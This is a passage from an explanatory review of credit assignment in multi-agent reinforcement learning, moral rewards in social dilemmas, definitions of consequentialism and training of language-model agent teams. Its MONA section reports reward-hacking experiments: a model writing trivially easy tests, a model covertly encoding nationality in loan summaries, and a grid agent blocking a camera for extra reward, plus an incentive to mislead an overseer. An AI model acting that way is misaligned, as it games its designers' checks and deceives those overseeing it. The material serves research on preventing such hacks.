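The same proof shows why a difference reward can still leave both robots going Left. Suppose robot B always goes Left and robot A's default action is standing still, which earns the team nothing. Robot A's difference reward is then 6 for Left and 0 for Right. If the default is Left instead, the rewards are 0 and −6. Left is better by 6 in both cases, so both robots going Left is still an equilibrium. More generally, Wolpert and Tumer say that equilibria under factored rewards are local maxima of the team reward, which need not be the best possible outcome.

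A difference reward can also be 0 for an action that seems useful. If two firefighters treat the same patch of ground in the same way, each gets 0 because the other's work would have been enough. If a task needs three agents, an agent that starts alone also gets 0. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes an earlier method, D++, that addresses the second case by adding imagined copies of the agent and measuring how the team's score changes.

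The proof holds the other agents fixed, but an agent's action often changes what they do next. The designer must then undo those changes too when calculating the default term. Wolpert and Tumer demonstrated this with leaders who chose a night to go out and followers who had to go on the same night. In a simple version with two nights, a leader and its two followers earn 1 if they all go on night 1 and 0 if they all go on night 0. Suppose the designer calculates the default by moving the leader to night 0 and leaving its followers on night 1. This could never happen, but the payoff table still has an entry for it. If that entry is 2, the leader's difference reward for choosing night 1 is 1 − 2 = −1, and it learns to choose night 0. If the designer moves the followers too, the reward for night 1 is 1 − 0 = 1.

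In experiments with payoffs chosen to make such mistakes as harmful as possible, the team's results got worse over time. When the researchers then had a program estimate from attendance records which agents moved together, and include those agents in each default, the team soon reached the best possible result.

### The bar experiments

Wolpert and Tumer also tested difference rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar when it is neither empty nor crowded. Each week, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights. A night with y visitors was worth

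αy·e^(−y/6)

to the team, where α was the weight of that night. The value is highest with 6 visitors. Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for each night and adjusted the estimate for the night it had just attended.

The researchers compared three rewards and averaged the results over 50 runs. In one version of the problem only one night counted, and in the other all seven counted equally.

| Reward for each agent | Only one night counts | All nights count equally |
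|---|---|---|
| Team reward | Best result after 1,250 weeks | Best result after 6,500 weeks |
| Difference reward | Best result about 5 times sooner | Best result over 30 times sooner |
| Equal share of the night's value | Poor and getting worse | Poor and getting worse |

*General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report of these experiments, puts the fivefold difference at "more than 4 times".

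Equal shares fail because they are positive even when a visitor does harm. If every night has a weight of 1, six visitors are worth 2.21 and seven are worth 2.18. The seventh visitor's difference reward is therefore −0.03, which discourages the visit, whereas an equal share of 0.31 would encourage it.

When all nights count equally, the best arrangement puts 6 agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night, which is then worth almost nothing. Each of the 132 helps the team by staying on that night, where its presence makes almost no difference, though an observer who judged agents by their visible contributions would probably call it lazy.

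The differences come from the rewards, since every experiment used the same learning rule, which Wolpert and Tumer call extremely primitive. The agents did not forecast who would attend, and an accurate estimate of Tuesday's reward was enough to make an agent choose Tuesday. The experiments show how well the agents learned from each reward which actions helped, but not that any agent chose by predicting what would happen at the bar.

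### Counterfactual baselines

To calculate a difference reward, a designer must know what the team would have earned if the agent had acted differently. This usually requires a formula for the reward or a simulator that can rerun the same moment. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, uses a learned estimate instead. It works as follows:

1. During training, a centralised critic learns to predict the team's return for each joint action.
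2. The algorithm holds the other agents' actions fixed and obtains the critic's prediction for each action that one agent could have taken.
3. It averages these predictions, weighting each by how likely the agent was to take that action. This average is the counterfactual baseline.
4. It subtracts the baseline from the prediction for the action the agent actually took. The result is called the advantage.
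5. It makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

In symbols, the advantage of action a is

A(a) = Q(a, others) − Σ π(a′) Q(a′, others)

where Q is the critic's prediction, π(a′) is the probability that the agent takes action a′, and the sum covers all of its actions.

Suppose robot B goes Left and robot A currently goes Left with probability 0.8. An accurate critic predicts 6 if A goes Left and 0 if A goes Right, so the baseline is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8. The advantage is 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 for Left and 0 − 4.8 = −4.8 for Right. Training therefore makes A more likely to go Left, as a difference reward would.

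The baseline makes learning less noisy without changing its average direction. A policy-gradient method multiplies the gradient of log π(a) by the reward signal. If b is a baseline that does not depend on the chosen action, its average contribution is

Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) · b = b ∇Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves this and gives a condition under which a counterfactual baseline has less noise than the plain shared reward. An accurate baseline therefore leaves the agents training on the team reward. The idea has an early relative in the "Aristocrat" utility, which *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes as measuring the difference between an agent's actual action and its average action.

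In practice, the method depends on whether the critic correctly estimates what each agent contributes. Moghaddasi tested this with a simulated wildfire on a 64-by-64 grid. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft each chose among 20 combinations of movement and firefighting. The simulator could replay any moment with a different action but the same random events, so Moghaddasi could calculate exact difference rewards for one step.

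Teams trained on the shared reward had a burn score of 26.6%, where lower means less burning. Teams trained on the replayed difference rewards scored 20.9% and did better in all eight pairs of runs that started from the same random seed. Teams trained with a COMA-style critic did no better than those trained on the shared reward.

The critics predicted the team's returns well, accounting for about 90% of the variation. But the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replaying each action to the end of the episode. They also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before any training. Moghaddasi explains that a critic is trained only on the results of the actions agents took, so fitting those results well leaves the values of the other actions undetermined. Even 256 replays per action were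 too few to establish the correct order, so the study shows that the critics overstated the credit but doesn't establish whether their ranking was wrong.

The replayed reward counts only the burning that an agent prevents in the current step, so an agent could in principle earn more in total by letting a fire grow and repeatedly holding it back than by putting it out at once. The proof that a difference reward preserves the agent's ranking covers a single choice, not a sum of one-step rewards. Teams trained on this reward still reduced the burning.

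Exact comparisons also need more reward evaluations as the number of agents grows. *Look Back* (2026) compared methods on a one-step task with 8, 20 or 60 agents. With K agents, difference rewards needed 1 + K evaluations per episode and COMA needed 1 + 20K, which is 61 and 1,201 for 60 agents. When every method had 10 million evaluations in total, a newer method that needed 1 + 3K per episode did better than COMA for every team size. It also did better than difference rewards with 8 and 20 agents, and about as well with 60.

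Measured credit can also be too noisy to use. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) reports that in chains of language-model agents, the reliability of measured credit was 0.64 with two agents and 0.01 with ten, where 1 would mean no noise.

### Value decomposition

Value decomposition splits an estimate of the team's return into one part for each agent. In the simplest version, the parts add up:

Q(a, b) = Q_A(a) + Q_B(b)

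Each agent has a network that scores each of its actions. During training, the algorithm adds up the scores of the actions taken, compares the total with the team's return, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the difference. In deployment, each agent takes its highest-scoring action. The total is highest when each agent's score is highest, so these separate choices produce the joint action with the highest estimated return.

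The two robots show what happens when the team reward is not a sum. The best-fitting estimates depend on which actions the robots try during training:

| Joint action | Actual reward | Estimate if each robot goes Right 50% of the time | Estimate if each robot goes Right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Left | 6 | 2 | 5.84 |
| One each way | 0 | 4 | 1.44 |
| Both Right | 10 | 6 | −2.96 |

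If the robots try both actions equally often, the estimates are poor but still lead both robots to go Right. If they go Right only 10% of the time, the estimate for both going Right is negative, and both robots go Left. The switch happens when they go Right 37.5% of the time, the same threshold as for robots that learn separately.

No sum can fit these payoffs, because whether Right is good for robot A depends on what B does. *COSAC* (2026) treats such interactions as errors in the fit, and adds terms for pairs of agents in one game where the interactions matter. QMIX, a well-known method, allows any combination of the parts in which raising one part never lowers the total. This does not help here, because it still implies that A has one best action whatever B does.

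Each agent keeps its own numbers after training, unlike agents trained with a centralised critic. Only the differences between robot A's numbers are meaningful, because adding 5 to all of them and subtracting 5 from all of B's leaves every total unchanged. The training therefore does not support reading A's number for Left as its forecast of the team reward. In the last column of the table, Left is worth 4.4 more than Right. This difference reflects how B behaved during training, and the numbers do not change if B changes its policy.

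### Mixing own and group rewards

Designers can also combine individual and group rewards, which they might do because a purely shared reward can fail. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), drones trained on a shared reward failed to learn the task once the grid they searched was large enough, whereas drones trained on individual rewards did better.

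In the prisoner's dilemma, let each agent's objective be its own reward plus w times its partner's. The objective is the agent's own reward when w = 0 and the sum of both rewards when w = 1. If B cooperates, A's objective is 3 + 3w for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so A cooperates when w is above 2/3. If B defects, A's objective is 5w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting, so A cooperates when w is above 1/4.

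| Weight on the partner's reward | A's best response |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect whatever B does |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Do the opposite of what B does |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate whatever B does |

With a weight of 0.5, the pair can settle into an equilibrium where A always cooperates and B always defects. An observer might conclude that A is generous and B is selfish, although both give their partner's reward the same weight.

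Another option is to give each agent the sum of the individual rewards that its actions affect. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player affects both rewards, so each would train on the sum of both. In a fleet of 100 drones, a drone that affects only itself and two neighbours would train on the sum of those three drones' rewards. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) shows that choosing the rewards with a graph of who affects whom leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. A bound on the size of the noisy updates then depends on the graph instead of on the square of the number of agents.

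The weights used in training need not match the standard by which designers judge the team. In *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026), agents train on their own reward minus a share of a penalty for breaking a common limit. If one of four agents bears 70% of the penalty, the penalty counts 2.8 times as much in its training as it would with an equal share. The rewards, costs and limits used to evaluate the finished policies stay the same. An agent that is unusually careful about the limit may therefore have been trained with a larger share of the penalty, even though the limit matters no more to the designer in its case.

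Agents can also learn to set these rewards for one another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, let each agent give rewards to the others and learn which ones improved its own results. In one game, an agent must pull a lever and lose 1 before the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Agents that learned only from their own rewards never earned anything positive. Adding an ordinary action for rewarding a partner is unlikely to help, because the reward affects the partner's behaviour only after many learning updates, often in later episodes. Yang and colleagues therefore trained agents to choose rewards by calculating how those rewards would change the partner's next policy. With this method, the agents consistently reached the best result.

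They also prove that two such agents reach mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, defecting gains A at most 2, so a payment of more than 2 for cooperating makes cooperation its better choice. A partner trained this way might cooperate to get the payment, or only because past payments reinforced the habit. If its policy is frozen, it may keep cooperating after the payments stop.

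### From the training reward to the agent's goal

Shared and per-agent rewards are both evidence about the behaviour that training selected, but neither fully shows what the agent's own goal is. That goal may also be something that only accompanied the reward in training, as happens in goal misgeneralisation.

| Training signal | What it selects for | What it leaves open about the agent's goal | What an analyst may infer |
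|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | Joint policies that earn the team a high reward | Whether the agent wants the team reward, wants something else or has only a habit | The joint policy did well in training, but this agent may have contributed nothing |
| Own reward | Policies that earn the agent a high reward beside its training partners | Whether it cares about its partners at all | Harm to partners did not count against an action unless it also affected the agent's own reward |
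| Difference reward | Actions that raise the team reward, given what the others do | Whether it wants the team to do well or wants credit for itself | Its usual actions probably helped in training, if the default was right |
| Counterfactual baseline | The same as a shared reward, if the critic is accurate | The same as for a shared reward | Its actions probably helped only if the critic's credit was accurate, which good predictions of the return do not show |
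| Value decomposition | Actions with the highest part of the estimated return | Whether its numbers stand for any outcome it wants | The order of its numbers shows what it will do, but their size is not a forecast |
| Mixed reward | Policies that do well by the weighted total | Whether it wants both parts, or one as a means to the other | The weights show the trade-off made in training, which may not be the agent's own |

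An experiment can narrow down the goal of an agent A that was trained on the sum of rewards in the prisoner's dilemma and always cooperates. The experimenter keeps A's own rewards the same but lowers B's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 1, and A can observe the change. If B cooperates, the sum is now 4 when A cooperates and 5 when A defects. An agent whose goal is a high sum and that expects B to cooperate should switch to defecting. An agent that cooperates out of habit or values cooperating for its own sake will not switch.

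## Rewarding outcomes and rewarding kinds of action

A reward can depend on the outcome of an action, as a team reward does, or on the kind of action, regardless of the outcome. Researchers often call an agent consequentialist if its reward depends on outcomes, but that describes the reward, not how the trained agent chooses.

Suppose a delivery robot's reward falls by 5 each time it blocks a colleague's path and depends on nothing else. The robot can block one colleague now to fetch a trolley, or go without the trolley and have to block a colleague on each of the next two steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, blocking now lowers its return by 5, and going without the trolley lowers it by 4.5 + 4.05 = 8.55. A robot that forecasts both results and picks the option with the higher return blocks the colleague now. This robot meets all four of Arbital's conditions, even though its reward depends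 only on whether it obeys a rule.

Conversely, a reward for outcomes can produce only a habit. Some of the best evidence for this comes from experiments that trained agents on rewards modelled on moral theories.

### Moral rewards in social dilemmas

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared six kinds of agent. They differed only in their rewards:

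| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both players' payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue-equality | 1 minus the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue-mixed | An equal mix of the equality reward and a scaled-down kindness reward |

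The Utilitarian and Virtue-equality rewards score outcomes, while the Deontological and Virtue-kindness rewards score kinds of action. Every agent used the same Q-learning rule, with a discount factor of 0.9, and saw what both players had done in the previous round. The researchers paired every type with every other type and with itself, in three games:

| Game | Each, if both cooperate | Each, if both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator |
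|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The Utilitarian, Deontological, Virtue-kindness and Virtue-mixed agents always cooperated, so they did well with one another and the Selfish agent exploited them in every run. These four types also cooperated with one another in every run of the other two games. Two Selfish agents cooperated in 21% of runs of the volunteer's dilemma, and both defected in 36% of runs of the stag hunt.

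Two Virtue-equality agents both defected in half of the runs of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection earns them the full reward because it gives them equal payoffs. In longer runs, they slowly moved towards cooperation.

An observer could not have told the Utilitarian and Deontological agents apart by watching them play. The Deontological agent kept cooperating with a Selfish partner, but the rule in its reward does not explain why. Once the partner has defected, cooperating and defecting both earn 0, and neither has to lead to a penalty later. The agent's estimates for the two actions should therefore be equal, and its choice probably depended on how the program broke ties.

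### An outcome reward that produced a habit

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used similar rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model. The model read a table of payoffs and the players' previous moves, then answered "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). Each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator 0. The researchers trained separate copies on the model's own payoff, the sum of both players' payoffs, a penalty of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, and the model's own payoff combined with that penalty. In the main experiments, the partner played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move.

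The copy trained on the sum learned to cooperate, and the copy trained on the penalty almost never defected against a cooperator. The copy trained on both its own payoff and the penalty also learned not to defect against a cooperator, but cooperated only about half the time overall. The copy trained on its own payoff learned to defect. Over five rounds with a tit-for-tat partner that starts by cooperating, always defecting earns 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 and always cooperating earns 15. A planner seeking a high total would therefore have cooperated. The model may have learned to defect because the reward for each move was only that round's payoff.

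The researchers then tested the trained models on five games, including the original one, with new names for the actions and a partner that moved at random. The model trained on the sum of payoffs cooperated almost every time, regardless of its partner's last move or the game's payoffs. In one of the games, a high sum required defecting, so the model did badly on the objective it was trained to maximise. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it learned a bias towards cooperation because mutual cooperation was best in the training game, or that it could not take its partner's last move into account.

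Two further tests point to habit. The model could not adjust when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2". Prompts that used the same action names but contained no payoffs tended to produce a similar pattern of choices, especially if they mentioned a game or another agent's move. This is good evidence that an outcome reward produced something close to a habit in this model. A larger model, or one trained on many different games, might learn to compare payoffs.

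A model can also store choices that someone else worked out, like the lookup table an engineer filled in by planning. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices for a self-interested player and for a morally motivated one, then trained GPT-4o to give those answers.

High scores on new moral dilemmas also leave open whether a model counts as consequentialist. In *MoralReason* (2025), training a language model towards utilitarian reasoning raised its agreement with utilitarian choices on unfamiliar dilemmas by 0.757, to 0.964. Training towards deontological reasoning raised agreement with deontological choices by 0.450, to 0.657. These scores measure which choices the models favoured, but a model could favour the utilitarian option because it recognises that kind of answer.

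### Cooperation that depends on past rewards

*Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses "consequentialist" in yet another sense. Its agent judges its partner by results, cooperating if its own rewards so far have been high enough and defecting otherwise. This is useful when the agent cannot see what its partner does.

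To build the agent, the researchers first train two policies in self-play. Training each player on its own reward gives a selfish policy, and training both on the sum of rewards gives a cooperative one. The agent then switches between the two according to a threshold:

T = (1 − α)R_CC + αR_CD

Here R_CC is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, R_CD is its average reward when it cooperates and its partner defects, and α sets how lenient it is. The agent uses the cooperative policy while its average reward is above T.

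With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the previous section, R_CC is 3 and R_CD is 0, so an α of 0.2 gives a threshold of 2.4. Suppose both players cooperate for 10 rounds and the partner then starts to defect. The agent's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.73, 2.5 and 2.31, so it cooperates for three more rounds before it defects. If the partner then cooperates once while the agent defects, the agent earns 5, its average rises to 2.5 and it cooperates again. If both players had first cooperated for 100 rounds instead of 10, the partner would have had to defect for 25 rounds before the agent defected.

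The rule for switching between the cooperative and selfish policies needs no forecast while the agent is playing. It compares a past average with a fixed number, as a thermostat compares a temperature with its setting. The researchers did the forecasting beforehand, when they proved what the rule would achieve and simulated games to set the thresholds. The two policies might contain forecasts of their own, but the switching rule doesn't, so it fails Arbital's conditions despite its name.

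The proof covers games in which any pair of policies leads to a stable long-run average reward, wherever the game starts. In the long run, a partner that always cooperates gets the full reward of mutual cooperation, while one that keeps the agent's average below the threshold gets no more than it would from mutual defection. The partner therefore does better by cooperating than by exploiting the agent.

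The researchers tested the agent in a game where two players fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. A young fish is worth 1, or 3 if it reaches the other side and matures, so cooperating means leaving young fish for the partner. The agent kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting it.

They also compared it with a forward-looking agent from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017). That agent sees each of its partner's actions, estimates how much the partner will gain by defecting, and defects for a while itself once the total gain is too large. The test was a version of the video game Pong in which the player who scores a point gains 1 and the other player loses 2. In a riskier version, the other player loses 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing,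 so the expected loss is still 2.

The first two columns of results show how much an agent loses against a defector by using each strategy instead of defecting. The last two show how much its partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting.

| Agent's strategy | Against a defector, standard | Against a defector, risky | Partner's gain from cooperating, standard | Partner's gain from cooperating, risky |
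|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −18.4 | −23.6 | −12.3 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | −18.4 | −22.6 |
| Judge by past rewards | −4.6 | −12.2 | 3.3 | −5.7 |
| Judge by forecasts | −5.2 | −3.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Judging by past rewards worked as well as forecasting in the standard game and needed much less computation, but in the risky game it no longer gave the partner a reason to cooperate. After the partner scores ten points in the risky game, there is still a 35% chance that the agent has lost nothing, so the agent may take too long to notice that it is being exploited.

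Peysakhovich and Lerer call the forward-looking strategy "intention-based" because it judges the partner's action by the effects expected at the time. This strategy is closer to Arbital's sense of consequentialism than the one they call consequentialist, though it forecasts the partner's gains and then responds by a fixed rule.

They acknowledge other limits. Their guarantees hold only in the long run and do not cover a partner that wants to destroy value rather than just profit. The method assumes that any two cooperative policies work together, so it does not solve coordination problems such as which side of the road to drive on. They also define cooperation as maximising the sum of rewards, although people care about fairness and social norms too.

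### Rewriting a rule as a ranking of outcomes

Consequentialising is a general method for turning rules about actions into rankings of outcomes. It counts the act itself as part of its outcome. For example, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* consequentialises an absolute ban on lying by having each person assign infinite disvalue to their own lies, so that maximising value never permits a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have mostly done this hoping to keep consequentialism while avoiding the counterintuitive implications of utilitarianism.

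If every moral theory could be rewritten this way, calling a theory consequentialist would say nothing about it. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories cannot be. He takes consequentialism to be the claim that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and that an act is right if and only if it leads to a world ranked at least as high as every available alternative. He proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

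- **Agent neutrality:** Any two agents with the same options may choose the same ones.
- **No moral dilemmas:** At least one option is always permitted.
- **Dominance:** If one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second is wrong whenever the first is available.

A rule that forbids each person to violate rights, even to prevent more violations by others, breaks agent neutrality. Suppose that in one world you violate a right and I violate none, and in another we swap places. If each of us could choose between these worlds, the rule would require me to choose the first and you to choose the second. A theory with absolute prohibitions breaks the second condition if the prohibitions can conflict.

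Brown's example for dominance is a theory whose verdicts no single ranking can reproduce. It permits any option with at least 80% of the highest available total well-being. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cut-off falls to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes right although the one worth 100 is still available.

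Brown's result is compatible with Shah's construction, which gives any policy a utility function that it maximises. Shah's function depends on the agent's whole history, which can include the options it had. When it does, no outcome appears in two different sets of options, so the dominance condition rules nothing out. Brown objects to rankings that depend on the agent or on the options, because many such rankings would fit a theory equally well and there would be no single good to maximise.

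Two papers raise stronger objections to consequentialising. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that the method fails even for standard theories such as Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) argues that the method undermines the appeal of consequentialism. Part of that appeal is an outcome-based view of action on which killing and letting die do not differ in themselves. A consequentialiser who ranks killing as the worse outcome gives up that view.

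Brown's definition concerns which acts are right rather than how people decide, so a theory can meet it even if its followers use rules of thumb. Conversely, a robot can choose by consequences in Arbital's sense even though its rule breaks dominance. For example, it might forecast the results of several routes and take any route at least 80% as good as the best.

Rewriting a rule as a ranking of outcomes can also change what a planner does. If the delivery robot ranks outcomes by how often it blocks colleagues, it will block one now to avoid blocking two later. It won't do this if it treats the rule as a limit on its current action. To produce the same choice, a ranking must depend on time and treat blocking now as worse than any amount of blocking later.

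Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes preferences over future states of the world from preferences over other things, such as what the agent does along the way. Consequentialising blurs this distinction. Suppose two plans leave a building in the same state an hour from now, but one involves blocking a colleague. A robot with preferences only about that future state is indifferent between the plans. A robot that prefers not to block anyone has a preference about how it acts, even if it uses forecasts to satisfy it. Byrnes's distinction concerns what an agent ranks, while Arbital's conditions concern how it uses the ranking. An experimenter could test for preferences about how the robot acts by keeping the end result the same and changing only how the robot gets there.

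### Limiting how far ahead reward reaches

A designer can also change how much later outcomes count in the training reward. If the delivery robot's discount factor is 0, blocking a colleague now carries a penalty of 5 and going without the trolley carries none, because later penalties do not count. The robot therefore obeys the rule now, even though it will break the rule twice later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this idea to prevent a form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. They are concerned with hacks that need several steps, where an early action sets up a reward for a later one. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, replaces the usual training objective:

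ordinary training: reward now + expected discounted later rewards

MONA: reward now + approval now

Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful an action will be for the future. It must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look good to the overseer. The overseer therefore does much of the forecasting that would otherwise happen in the agent's training.

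Of Arbital's conditions, MONA mainly targets the ranking of outcomes. The agent may still be able to predict an action's consequences, but training gives it no reason to prefer actions for their later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using causal diagrams. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA limits that incentive to the current state, reward and approval. The agent can therefore still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

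In the first of three settings used to test MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. Ordinary training led it to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. MONA used the same rewards but did not let the reward for the code affect how the model learned to write tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate high-quality tests.

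In the second setting, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. With MONA, the model performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change hardly affected its performance.

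The third setting was a grid in which an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 at every step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. The intended solution earns 0.94 if it takes 6 steps, and the hack earns 1.85 if it takes 15. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned the hack, while the MONA agent pushed in one box. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did well without the hack.

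The protection works only if approval does not depend on actual results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen model made from each summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, because this led the frozen model to make decisions that scored better.

These experiments measured rewards, code quality and the effect of changing an applicant's nationality, but not whether the agents still predicted later outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that removing an incentive from training does not guarantee that the trained agent lacks long-term goals, since a language model might acquire them in another way. MONA does not prevent one-step hacks, such as flattering a user in a single reply. It may also stop an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise, such as a move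 by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder.

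## Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model some text, called its context, carries out the action the model writes in reply, adds the result to the context and repeats. These agents can read an objective, discuss it and divide up the work, so a team of them can get its objective from words as well as from a reward.

### How the objective reaches the agents

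A designer can give every agent the same instruction. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) told each agent in a guessing game that its goal was to help the group's guesses add up to a mystery number. This instruction describes an outcome, so a model that understands it has a basis for ranking outcomes, though the model may not use that basis. Evaluators can check whether it does by changing the instruction, which is much easier than changing a reward and retraining. Suppose two language models play the two-robot game with a shared instruction that lists the payoffs and asks them to earn as much as possible for the team, and both go Right. If the evaluator swaps the payoffs for both-Left and both-Right, a pair that pursues the team's payoff should go Left. The models can respond immediately because the new payoffs are in their context.

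A designer can instead give each agent a role, such as writing code or testing it. Role instructions mostly describe kinds of action, so a tester can report every fault it finds without predicting whether its reports help the team finish. Good work in a role is therefore weak evidence that an agent ranks outcomes by how much they help the team. Better evidence comes from cases where the role and the team's objective conflict. If the team is short of time, for example, reporting trivial faults might make it miss its deadline. A tester that foresees this and wants the team to succeed would report only the serious faults.

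Training on a team reward changes the model's parameters and can be done without describing the objective to the model. It reinforces whatever behaviour earned the reward, which may involve forecasting, habit or both. Teams trained this way usually also receive instructions, so an evaluator has to vary the instructions to find out how much of the behaviour depends on them.

### One reward for a whole organisation

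Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents. Training works as follows:

1. One agent, the CEO, reads the task, plans an organisation and hires up to eight specialists, each with its own role.
2. All the agents use the same model parameters and differ only in their contexts.
3. The agents work in parallel on shared files. They coordinate through a message board and direct messages, and can read the full record of any teammate's work.
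4. The run stops when the CEO finishes, the environment ends the task or time runs out.
5. The algorithm adds up the rewards that all the agents earned.
6. It compares this total with the totals from other runs of the same task, in groups of 16.
7. If the run did better than its group, the algorithm makes everything the agents wrote in it more likely. If the run did worse, it makes all of it less likely.

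The method does no credit assignment, so a good run reinforces helpful and unhelpful work equally. It relies on many runs to average out the noise.

The team reward alone does not favour working in parallel, because slow and fast runs with the same result receive the same reward. The time limit changes this by cutting off slow runs before they reach their full reward. Zarov and colleagues raised the limit from two hours to just over five during training. They also penalised runs in which the CEO hired fewer specialists than the budget allowed, so a CEO may hire a full team without predicting that the extra specialists will help.

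The coordination problem in the two-robot game remains when the robots share parameters. If both use one policy whose initial probability of going Right is below 0.375, training leads both to go Left, just as when they learn separately. Language-model agents can avoid this, since one of them can propose going Right before either moves.

After 200 training steps, the model's average score on 16 benchmarks had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. On a set of advanced mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% with eight specialists and 23.8% alone. The organisation did better than the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 points on average over all 16, but worse on two of the three software benchmarks. Most of the gain came from more computation. A single agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain, but took about three times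 as long.

Skill at working alone did not guarantee skill at working in a team. Nemotron 3 Super, which another developer trained from the same starting point, scored lower as an organisation than as a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

The organisations also changed how they worked. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In software tasks, plans that simply gave each agent a different component became less common, and plans with separate stages for building, testing and reviewing became more common. These changes also appeared on tasks outside the training set. They are consistent with agents predicting that reviews will catch mistakes, but also with a habit of reviewing. Tasks in which a review cannot help would distinguish these explanations.

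Other methods train each agent on its own part in the teamwork. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* trains each agent on its own contribution to the joint score. Its agents can write one after another, with the last one's text as the team's answer. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for sharing information that makes the correct answer look more probable to the team. They measure this by surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer given an agent's evidence. If a message raises p from 0.25 to 0.5 for each of two teammates, the team's surprisal falls by 2 bits. An agent trained this way might share information because it predicts that the team will then decide better, or it might have come to value sharing for its own sake.

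### Ability and the willingness to use it

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with this score:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Acting at random gives 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds 17 cm, so its score is 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

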